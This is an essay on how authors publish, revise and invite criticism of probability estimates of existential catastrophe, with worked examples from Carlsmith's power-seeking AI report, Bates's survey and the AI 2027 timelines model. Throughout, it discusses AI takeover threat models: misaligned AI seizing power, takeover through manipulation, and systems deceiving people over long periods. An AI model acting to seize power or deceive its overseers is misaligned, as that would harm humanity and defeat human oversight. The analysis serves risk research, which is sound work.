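The mean is the chance of catastrophe. If the first model were true in 1,000 worlds and the second in another 1,000, about one world in the first group would suffer a catastrophe and about 200 in the second, which is 10% of the total. The geometric mean is 1.4%, which is the midpoint on a scale of ratios because it is about fourteen times 0.1% and about a fourteenth of 20%, but it is the wrong number for working out how many catastrophes to expect.

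The health economist Alex Bates faced this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginal experts. Respondents assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and gave probabilities for steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AGI escapes human control and causes an existential catastrophe. When Bates asked for that probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

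Bates then ran a simulation, borrowing a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humans see no sign of aliens. The computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The headline estimate, a kind of geometric mean, was 1.6%.

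The results cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the next step can't raise that. Bates concluded that most forecasters had overlooked this effect, and that a risk below 3% is "more probable than not".

If Bates's own figures are right, the chance of catastrophe can't be 1.6%. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. A commenter on the essay made the same argument with a different cut-off, and another gave the arithmetic mean of the results as 9.65%.

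Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't lower the mean by itself. When a computer draws the inputs independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Most of the drop to 1.6% therefore comes from the kind of average that Bates chose. (The 18.7% is higher than 9.65%, which suggests that the survey averages behind it were not plain means either.)

In the comments, one reader illustrated the problem with a fair coin toss that decides which of two other coins to flip. One of these lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, so the overall chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, and the same method also gives 9.9% for tails, so the two don't add up to 100%. Bates answered that the essay used the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). That method does give 50% in this case.

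The geometric mean of the odds fails when the possibilities are lopsided. If a player's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the player will win 25% of the time, but the geometric mean implies 9%. A bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking, because it gains $5 on average at 25%, but someone who believed the 9% would refuse it.

The geometric mean of the odds does have a use. Several people in the discussion thought it a good default for pooling forecasts from people who are about equally reliable, and Bates's data were forecasts of that kind. One commenter suggested using it to combine people's answers to each question, and then taking the plain mean over whatever uncertainty was left. Bates was open to either average and cared much more that readers should see the whole distribution. The summaries answer different questions:

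| Question | Summary to use | Result in Bates's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the catastrophe, for a bet or a budget? | Mean | 9.65% |
| What level is the risk equally likely to be above or below? | Median | Just under 3% |
| What is a fair compromise between equally reliable forecasters? | Often the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| How likely is it that the danger is extreme? | Share of results above a threshold | About 5% are at 50% or higher |

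The 3% claim is about the median, and it is sensitive to whose answers are used. Bates repeated the simulation with only the self-described experts, and again with adjusted answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases only about 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%, so the risk was more likely than not to be above 3%.

Bates also admitted that the method handles linked inputs badly. Suppose one respondent answers 90% to both of two questions and another answers 10% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers at random adds two combinations of 9% that neither person believes, and the mean falls to 25%. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, the simulation produces too few very high results and its mean is too low.

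It can also be unclear what a "world with a 3% risk" means. Bates gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a bad electrician called Smith wired it, the chance is 50%, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the right precautions differ so much. A distribution is worth publishing when, as in this example, it depends on a fact that someone could discover. But one commenter pointed out that any 10% risk can be divided up in endless ways, such as equal chances of 1% and 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. Much of the spread in Bates's results came from disagreement between people rather than from a hidden fact like who wired the house. An author who publishes a distribution of probabilities should therefore say what differs between its low end and its high end.

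### What an expected revision implies today

Anyone who publishes a provisional estimate expects to revise it, and the revisions they expect limit what the estimate can reasonably be now. Suppose an author thinks a forthcoming study will leave them at either 10% or 20%, with equal probability. They should say 15% today. As with the traveller's missed bus, the overall chance is the average of the chances under each result, weighted by how likely each result is. The chance under each result is what the author would believe after seeing it, so today's estimate has to equal the weighted average of the possible future ones.

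*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a forecaster can often guess which way an estimate will move even when the expected change is zero, though many people assume otherwise. In early 2022, Lewis might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Since he thought Macron was ahead, he also expected the next piece of news to be good for Macron. Good news might raise the estimate to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but the estimate is more likely to rise than fall.

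Deadlines have the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war within ten years, spread evenly over the period. After one peaceful year, the chance of war in the remaining nine is about 9%. The forecaster can be 99% sure of making that small reduction, with a 1% chance that war breaks out first and the figure rises to 100%. An estimate of the risk by 2070 should fall gradually in the same way if nothing else changes. An author who keeps such a figure constant for ten years has in effect raised their estimate of the risk in the years that remain.

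Some estimates should rise before they fall. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill everyone aboard, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will appear after one mile. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably harmless may grow more worried as it approaches, and relax only after it arrives.

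The rule does limit how large a predictable rise can be. If someone at 5% thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible future credences to at least 6%, above their current 5%. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. The limit is especially strict for very small estimates. Carlsmith notes that someone at 0.00002%, a figure Thorstad once gave for the risk from AI, should allow at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that would justify 0.2%. The limit also applies to people who are almost certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

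### Why 5% became more than 10%

By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought in April 2021 that his estimate would probably never reach 10%, but it had passed that by May 2022. He thinks his first figure was unreasonable, though a single surprise of this size doesn't prove it.

He found the problem by working out what risk his 5% estimate implied if APS systems, the planning and strategically aware AI of his first premise, became feasible by 2070. He had given that a 65% chance, so the implied risk was only about 8%. He expected to be much more frightened than that if he faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. If he would have said 20% at that point, for example, his estimate in 2021 should have been at least 65% × 20%, or 13%.

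Any author can check an estimate by picking a development they think is likely, imagining that it has happened, and asking what they would then believe. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future AI system will be alarmingly capable. This person would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if the system is that capable and 10% if it isn't, which makes 42% overall. If they say 10% when asked directly, they probably haven't taken the likely future seriously.

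The check works only if the author trusts their later reaction. Someone with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then. He adds that an author who expects to defer to their future self if they become more worried should also be ready to do so if they become less worried.

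Carlsmith is just as wary of applying the rule too strictly. A person who once dismissed the risk might keep their new estimate low despite troubling evidence, to avoid looking inconsistent. Carlsmith thinks it is better to say "oops" and move to the right figure at once. He describes his own first estimate as simply wrong.

Most revisions should probably be much smaller than his. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person's estimate could well move by a percentage point in most weeks. If a credence starts at 10% and moves only in one-point steps, with equal chances of going up or down, it takes an average of 900 steps to reach 0% or 100%, which is nearly one a week over twenty years. Critics of the post replied that evidence may arrive in a few large jumps, which would mean far fewer steps, and the post also advises against forcing a change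 every week. Still, in a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions about world politics, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled forecasters tended to stick to their first answer or make rare, large changes.

### Keeping a record of changes

When an author revises an estimate often, several versions may circulate at once. Carlsmith handled part of this problem well by leaving his original 5% estimate and its six credences in place and adding a dated note that his estimate was now above 10%. The note appears in the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities, so a reader who sees either figure elsewhere can work out when he held it.

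The note did not list which credences had changed, and Bates looked for the new values but couldn't find them. Making the first premise certain would have raised the total only to 7.9%, so at least one other premise, or the allowance for scenarios outside the six premises, must have changed. A critic in 2022 could not tell which of his arguments to revisit. The essay explaining why 5% had been too low came out a year later and didn't include new credences either.

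A better record includes the date of every version, the old figures and the reason for each change. The reason matters because the same change in the estimate can come from new evidence, a corrected mistake, a critic's argument, less time before the deadline or a new definition of the catastrophe. If the definition has changed, the old and new figures are not comparable, and the author should recalculate the old one under the new definition if possible.

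The author should also say what would cause the next change. Here is a record for the invented pandemic estimate, which began as a 20% chance of a very deadly engineered pandemic multiplied by a 10% chance that the damage is permanent:

> My estimate is now 1.2% (version 2, 10 September 2026), down from 2% (version 1, 2 March 2026). I have lowered the chance of permanent damage from 10% to 6% because a historian sent me three cases of recovery I had not known about. The other input is still 20%, and the definition and deadline have not changed. If I worked on this for another week, I would expect to end up between 0.5% and 3%. A team of historians will publish a larger review of such recoveries next year. I think there is a 75% chance that it will lower my estimate to 0.8% and a 25% chance that it will raise it to 2.4%.

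The author expects the 1.2% estimate to fall, but readers can still check that it is coherent, since 75% × 0.8% plus 25% × 2.4% is 1.2%. If the author had written 4.8% instead of 2.4%, the average would have been 1.8%, and the author should have published that figure in September.

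## How can readers put their own reasoning in place of the author's?

In the invented pandemic example, the author lowered the estimate from 2% to 1.2% because a historian sent three cases of recovery. If the historian had written only that 2% seemed too high, the author would have had nothing to act on. What readers can contribute also depends partly on what the author provides. Some tools only let readers add their own number beside the author's, while others let them change the inputs and recalculate, or change the model's structure.

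### Recording a rival number

By 2020 the researcher Michael Aird had often come across the results of the 2008 survey that put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. He believed the survey had influenced his change of career, although it was informal and apparently had only 13 respondents. He expected people to rely on Ord's figures in the same way for years to come. His *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) therefore lists every estimate he could find of existential risks and similarly extreme outcomes, and he asked readers for additions and corrections. He hoped that a variety of figures would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their effects on a reader would partly cancel out.

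Errors in the estimates won't cancel out if most of them are in the same direction, and Aird points out that people who make such estimates tend to be unusually worried about existential risk. One reader wanted more consistent questions so that the answers would be easier to compare and combine, but Aird could not provide them afterwards because the people in his list had already answered different ones. Readers who see a rival number in a database can tell that somebody disagrees, but not which step they disagree about.

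### Changing the inputs

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model that runs in a web browser. Readers set a slider for each premise and see the chance that it and all the earlier premises hold. A button shows the answers of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, with a median risk of 9.15%.

The diagram behind the sliders has three parts. The top half contains Carlsmith's chain. The bottom left contains general reasons to trust or distrust any argument of this kind, such as the record of past predictions about technology, or how new species have displaced older ones. The bottom right combines the two, using weights the reader chooses. Suppose a reader gets 5% from the chain and 1% from the general reasons. Her weighted average is 4% if she gives the chain three times as much weight, and 3% if she weights the two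 equally.

When the model's builders widened the uncertainty around all six of Carlsmith's inputs, the median fell to about 0.75% but the mean hardly moved, as in Bates's simulation. They also found that the direction of the effect depends on the model's structure. If the model assumes that catastrophe happens unless people solve six problems, the same widening makes catastrophe look more likely. They concluded that neither shift is a reason to change one's estimate of the risk.

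They also hoped that a shared model would make arguments about AI more productive, as one had in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara in California. After decades of deadlock, a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since people arguing about AI may not share basic definitions, as everyone in that dispute could.

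A different forum writer built two calculators to estimate how likely humanity is to recover from disasters that don't cause extinction. In the simpler one, readers enter the chances of moving between states such as a preindustrial society, an industrial one and one that has settled several planets. With one early set of inputs, the writer put humanity's chance of eventually spreading to other stars at 52% today and 23% after a collapse to preindustrial conditions. Such a collapse would then be 56% as bad as extinction, because it removes 29 of the 52 points. The page's web address stores the inputs, so readers can share all their assumptions by sending the link. The full calculator has about 65 required parameters, which its author admits can feel overwhelming.

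The author wanted people to "debate the input rather than the output", and the comments show what that can achieve. One commenter thought recovery almost certain even if a natural disaster or a war killed everyone, because another intelligent species would probably evolve. The commenter assumed that this would take 132 million years on average and that the Earth would stay habitable for a billion more. With T as the number of millions of years available, the chance that no such species appears in time is:

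P(no new species) = e^(−T/132)

For a billion years, this gives a 0.05% chance of failure. The calculators' author replied that the Earth would probably become uninhabitable for intelligent life in 100 to 500 million years. Putting those figures into the commenter's formula raises the chance to between 2% and 47%. If they had exchanged only their final estimates, they would not have discovered that so much depended on the Earth's future climate.

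None of this requires software. Katja Grace gave a talk in 2023 that used slides and numbers she cheerfully described as made up. She treated thinking as a resource, like petrol, and estimated how much of the thinking done by AI would serve bad goals. She guessed that 28% of it would take place in agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. These agents would spend half of their thinking on goals of their own, and would also gain control of 20% of the thinking done by other AI systems. Half of their goals would be bad. The share that serves bad goals is then:

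(28% × 50% + 72% × 20%) × 50% = 14%

A listener who expects agents to do 60% of the thinking can redo this on paper and get 19%. Neither figure is a probability of disaster. To estimate that probability, Grace estimated how the shares might vary and found that more thinking went toward bad goals than good ones in 27% of possible worlds. She lowered this to about 18%, partly because AI systems with different bad goals might interfere with each other.

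Grace told her audience not to take much notice of her 28% estimate. She hoped they would spot steps that seemed wrong and do better, and one reader of the transcript tried to do so. Grace had argued that employers want only limited initiative, since a couple would not want their wedding planner to start fixing family problems. The reader answered that people limit a planner's job because they expect her to do the extra work badly, and that they would give a very capable planner a broader job. If the reader is right, Grace's estimate is probably too low.

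### Changing the structure

Readers can't use sliders to object to the steps themselves. Participants raised several such objections at a workshop on the Carlsmith model held by one of its builders. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward step for takeovers that happen quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure. Some wanted to split the premise about alignment into the chance that someone builds systems with the wrong aims and the difficulty of building safe ones. Careful developers might have safe systems to defend people with, even if reckless competitors didn't. The model has about 150 components, and the free edition of its software is limited to 101, so readers who want to make such changes may need a paid licence.

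Readers of Christiano's 2023 list drew diagrams to work out its structure. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* includes a flow diagram by Michael Trazzi and an interactive version whose maker asked readers, "Do you disagree with any?" Placing the numbers in a diagram requires deciding how they relate to each other, which a list can leave vague.

One reader who had made such a picture noticed a problem with it. The 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover was part of a total that covered only ten years, but the 22% chance of a takeover had no deadline. The list therefore doesn't determine what share of takeovers kill most people, although the picture made it look like half (11 out of 22). If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people later, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano had said that almost all of the takeover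 risk fell within the ten years, but the deaths could still come afterwards.

In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (2026) tried to build one structure that people with very different views could use. Their tree divides possible futures with questions such as whether AI makes a catastrophe more likely and whether most of the danger comes from a single AI system. Readers enter the probability of each branch and the chance of catastrophe within it.

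Two readers can then compare their trees to find where they disagree. In one example, the first reader puts the risk in futures with many dangerous AI systems at 10%, and the second puts it at 15%. Adopting the second reader's figure would raise the first reader's total by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that the first reader thinks such futures are 44% likely. Agreeing on one question can also push two readers' totals further apart. If the first reader is more pessimistic about everything else, adopting the second reader's higher figure raises a total that may already be the higher of the two.

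The team had assumed that a dangerous AI system would want the harm it caused. When they tried to divide that branch while building the tree, they realised they had neglected a scenario in which a powerful, well-meaning system causes harm by mistake. Commenters then pointed out that the finished tree had no question about whether today's alignment methods would keep working, or whether governments would agree to a strong treaty. Some also thought its questions about what an AI system knows and expects were irrelevant. Someone replying in the thread accepted that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

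One participant in the project built a different tree. In the group's early version, a dozen questions concerned the AI's abilities and only two concerned the world around it. *Are we locked into P(doom)* starts with the world and multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can change, that AI is able to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them. This covers harm from thousands of ordinary systems acting together, which a model of one dangerous AI would miss. But it also changes the outcome, because "doom" now means a decline that people can't keep up with, however much damage has been done so far. A 20% from this tree and a 20% from the group's would be probabilities of different events, so anyone who redraws a model should check that it still ends in the original event.

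Readers can also start from scratch with the calculator in *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this*, writing their own claims and joining them with "and", "or" and "not". Two extra sliders account for whatever the user has forgotten. If the listed factors give a claim a 40% chance, an unlisted requirement with an 80% chance of being met lowers it to 32%, while an unlisted alternative route with a 10% chance raises it to 46%. The maker offers the calculator as a way to express beliefs, not as evidence for them, and had trouble building useful maps of claims with it. The calculator also cannot show that two claims tend to be true together unless the user can explain why.

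Bayesian networks handle such links better. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them partly to make its assumptions clear and its models easy to extend. But they need more inputs, a limitation that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also mentions. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers. Few casual readers will supply eight, so an author who wants many replies may do better with a short chain and a warning about which steps are linked.

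### Why readers should answer first

A reader who sees "5%" before thinking about the question may settle on 4% or 7% without considering whether 0.1% or 40% fits her own reasoning better. Aird therefore put a link to a blank copy of his spreadsheet near the top of his post, before the link to everyone's estimates. Shah took the same precaution with Carlsmith's premises. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a procedure for groups in which experts give their own judgements, see the group's anonymous answers and then revise. The procedure is meant to limit groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities.

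Interactive models make this harder because they usually open with values already filled in. In December 2025, a group of forecasters released an online model of when AI would reach various abilities. It opened with the settings of one member, Eli Lifland, and a note on the page explained this. But several newspapers treated the result as the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings, which prevents the same mistake, but visitors still see a forecast before they make their own.

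The reset button on Herrington and colleagues' map sets everything to 50%, which is no more neutral, because the map's structure then determines the answer. It would be better to leave the boxes empty and show no total until the reader has filled them in.

### Whose judgement is it?

A reader who answers first may still be repeating someone else's view. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the reasons they have considered, giving no weight to whether other people agree. It can include other people's arguments. An all-things-considered estimate also considers what others believe and how trustworthy they seem. Lewis calls the first "credence by my lights" and the second "credence all things considered", as quoted in the EA Forum's *Independent impression*.

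An independent impression and a view adjusted for what other people believe are both useful. Aird's independent impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so he gave the idea less weight when choosing his research. He still thought his impression was worth reporting, because a community whose members share only their adjusted views can become too uniform and too confident.

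*EA Concepts* shows how the adjustment can mislead, using two equally good weather forecasters. Aaron says there is a 60% chance of rain. Max had thought 80%, but averages the two figures and replies "70%". Aaron then averages his 60% with Max's 70% and ends at 65%. He has counted his own estimate twice, because it already had half the weight in Max's 70%. If Max had given his original 80%, Aaron would have reached 70% as well.

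The error can be much larger when people treat shared evidence as separate. Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Old OB repost*, note that the best combination of two beliefs is sometimes more extreme than either. Suppose two people begin with a 1% credence in some catastrophe, and each finds evidence that raises it to 10%. That evidence multiplies the odds by 11, from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 9. If they found entirely separate evidence, someone who has both pieces should multiply the odds by 11 twice, which gives a credence of 55%. If they read the same report, the credence should stay at 10%. *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes the second case, in which Bob investigates a claim about AI using mostly the same sources as Alice and reaches a similar conclusion.

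*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that this happens often with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Its author suspects that people treat each other's dates as independent when most of them come from the same ten or so people. In a follow-up survey of 91 forum users, respondents said they deferred most often to themselves and to one researcher, Ajeya Cotra. Even those who said they deferred to themselves may have relied partly on others. One person who read the results said that dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo had strongly influenced views they thought of as their own.

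Asking many chatbots won't produce many independent opinions either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% among models, and from 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers. Language models learn from much of the same writing, so their agreement may reflect that writing more than the actual risk.

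An author should say where a number came from. In one sample answer in the post on deference, the speaker explains that they rely on Cotra's dates because she seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else. An author with a model should also report its output separately from their own belief. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes an earlier model of 11 claims that gave about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to the author, who adjusted for biases and for factors outside the model and ended at 3.38%. Changing one of the claims might move the 37.5% by a few points, but the adjustment divided it by about 11, so readers need to be able to challenge the adjustment too.

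### An invitation that readers can answer

Here is how the author of the invented pandemic estimate might ask for help:

> This is version 2 of my estimate of the chance that, before 2100, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen kills everyone or causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. I assume governments keep spending on prevention at about today's level. Before you look at my figures and reasons on the next page, please write down your own answers to two questions. How likely is it that a pandemic from an engineered pathogen kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100? If that happens, how likely is it that the damage is permanent? Then please read my reasons and tell me which step has the weakest support and which scenario I have missed. For example, neither step covers a pandemic that kills one person in twenty but leads to a nuclear war that ends civilisation. Please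 also tell me what number you would use in place of mine, and why. One number and one sentence are enough. Did you work that number out yourself, or are you relying on someone else's judgement, and if so, whose? If you would divide the problem differently, please send me your own steps. Please reply by 31 January 2027. I will publish the replies, with names only if you agree, and explain what I changed and what I didn't.

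If an author writes only "feedback welcome", readers have to guess what would help, and the easiest reply is that the estimate seems too high. With the longer invitation, a reader might answer that the second step is the weakest, that 3% is better than 6% because most societies in some study recovered within two centuries, and that the war scenario adds another 0.1%. The author can look up the study and calculate the estimate this reply implies, which is 20% × 3% + 0.1% = 0.7%. If five more people also suggest 3%, their answers to the last question will show whether they know of other studies or have all been talking to the first reader.

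## What has outside criticism changed in practice?

The pandemic estimate was published in the hope that replies would improve it. Experience with published models suggests that this hope is partly justified. Critics found mistakes in one forecast of AI progress, and correcting them moved its central date by more than two years. But people who reviewed Carlsmith's report or took part in organised debates about AI risk mostly learned where they disagreed, and few changed their estimates much.

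### A dozen reviews of Carlsmith's chain

Open Philanthropy asked people with varied views to review the draft of Carlsmith's report and published twelve of the reviews, some with his replies. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Each reviewer answered a standard list of questions, as Aschenbrenner (2021) did in *Alignment report reviewer questions*. For each premise, the reviewer said what was unconvincing and gave a rough probability. Open Philanthropy planned to pass the answers to Carlsmith to help him improve the next version.

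Ten reviewers gave probabilities that fit Carlsmith's six steps. The table lists them as percentages, with his own figures and those of a group of superforecasters who read the report later. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold.

| | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe ones much harder | Great damage | Permanent loss of power | Loss is a catastrophe | Overall |
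|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| **Carlsmith, 2021** | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
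| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| **Superforecasters, May 2023** | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The other two reviews don't fit the columns. Soares, who objected to the structure, regrouped the steps and arrived at more than 77%. An anonymous computer scientist gave less than 0.001%, but may have misread the last premise.

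Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to the premise about safe systems and 0.5% to the permanent loss of power, while Carlsmith had given 40% to each. Those two changes alone divide Carlsmith's total by 32,000.

The other nine reviewers in the table largely agree about incentives and about whether losing power would be a catastrophe, with the highest answer on each premise no more than about twice the lowest. They disagree far more about when the systems will be feasible, with answers from 10% to 90%. The highest answer is about five times the lowest on the difficulty of building safe systems, and also on whether the damage leads to a permanent loss of power. Answers on great damage run from 10% to 95%, although the second lowest is 40%.

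Wallace and the software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought they would probably do great damage if the first three premises held. The engineer expected the systems to arrive, but thought early warnings would prevent most of the damage. If such systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 20%, and the engineer's still about 2%.

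Breaking an estimate into steps can show a disagreement that the reviewer's own summary leaves out. Aschenbrenner wrote that his two main disagreements with Carlsmith were about "correction and catastrophe", meaning whether people could stop dangerous AI and how bad it would be if they failed. His total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's. His disagreement about correction halves the total, and the one about catastrophe nearly halves it again. But the largest single reduction, a factor of 2.6, comes from the 25% probability he gave the first premise, a subject on which he said he was not an expert.

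Carlsmith's replies narrowed the dispute about correction. Aschenbrenner expected dangerous systems to appear in a world full of other AI systems, companies and armed forces, which would hold them in check. Carlsmith answered that competition among machines need not help people, just as competition among humans has not given chimpanzees any power. He said people could keep up either by building safe APS systems that match the dangerous ones or by relying on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools and control over computing power. He thought the second approach would be a temporary fix at best, and that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much it would achieve.

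The same disagreement explains part of the gap on the last premise. Aschenbrenner reasoned that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible aims and would probably win. He concluded that an AI that did take over would probably have aims that were only slightly wrong, such as pursuing economic growth and neglecting opera. Carlsmith thought that, in most cases where the first five premises held, people would have wanted to stop the AI and been unable to. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's view of correction would have reason to give the last premise a higher probability too.

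Neither man changed a probability in the document. Aschenbrenner said his could change with research on whether many AI systems might deceive people in the same way over a long period, or whether one system might suddenly race ahead of the rest. Those questions are a much better guide to further work than the difference between 0.5% and 5%. When Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, he attributed the change to the inconsistency in his own expectations described earlier.

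### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy also agreed to pay $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, for a review of the report. Twenty-one superforecasters took part, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. They worked alone in September 2022, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgements. Everyone had a final chance to revise in May 2023.

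Multiplying their first three final medians gives a 42% chance that the world reaches the dangerous situation Carlsmith describes, about twice his 21%. Multiplying the last three gives a 0.5% chance that it then leads to existential catastrophe, about one fiftieth of his 25%. So they were more worried than he was that safe systems would be hard to build, but far more confident that people would contain the damage. Their low overall estimate came from this confidence, so a critic who argued with them about AI progress would have addressed the wrong steps.

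The superforecasters' medians also show how inconsistent a group's answers can be. Between the first round and the last, the product of the six medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. This can happen because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. The change also doesn't measure persuasion, because new people had joined.

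Some of the individual answers are harder to explain. One AI expert's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but that expert put the overall risk at 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but that expert's overall answer was 5%. These forecasters may have distrusted multiplying a long chain of probabilities, as Yudkowsky would, or they may have had a wider set of disasters in mind. Someone reusing their figures would have to find out why they differ, since the first forecaster's two figures are more than a factor of thirty apart.

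Carlsmith became slightly less confident in his own view. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he explains that the superforecasters' written arguments had mostly failed to move him, and that he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that won't be resolved for decades. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He still accepted that he should lower his confidence somewhat, because he would have raised it if the superforecasters had agreed with him. He added that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining the weights, so their numbers could contain information that their written arguments do not.

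### Correcting the AI 2027 timelines model

The second case is a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, not an estimate of the risk. Even a perfect forecast would settle little beyond the first of Carlsmith's premises. But the forecast's code was public, so critics could check much more than a list of probabilities.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group whose online model appeared in the last section, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. An accompanying statistical model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

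The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured. METR timed people on a range of tasks and recorded how long a task AI systems could complete with a given reliability. The authors began with tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which AI systems could complete 80% of the time, and assumed that this length would take 4.5 months to double. They gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then:

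4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, take about 29 months instead of the 45 they would take at a constant pace. The total never reaches 45 months no matter how many doublings are added, so the model allows an infinite number of doublings in less than four years.

In June 2025, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve therefore reaches infinity on the same date whether AI systems start with tasks of 15 minutes or of a billionth of a second. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the full simulation, cutting the starting task length to 15 billionths of a second. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

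Despite this behaviour, the curve might still be a fair approximation for a few years, as titotal acknowledged. But titotal also fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data. It had the same number of adjustable parameters and matched the data about equally well, so the data available then were not enough to choose between the two. By 2030, one curve predicts tasks of infinite length and the other predicts tasks that take a person a few months.

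Other criticisms were easier to settle, because anyone could compare the code with the authors' description of it:

| What titotal found | What kind of problem it was | What the authors did |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for how much AI speeds up research gave implausible results for past years | A bug in the code | Fixed it |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | A misleading presentation | Agreed and promised a more accurate one |
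| An argument for accelerating progress pointed the other way | A mistake in reasoning | Removed it |
| The write-up fitted a curve to a test of AI research skill, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen | An unclear description and perhaps an unnecessary step | Agreed to explain it and accepted that the step might not belong |
| The 10% shortening of each doubling had no margin for error | An uncertain input treated as fixed | Added a range in a later version |
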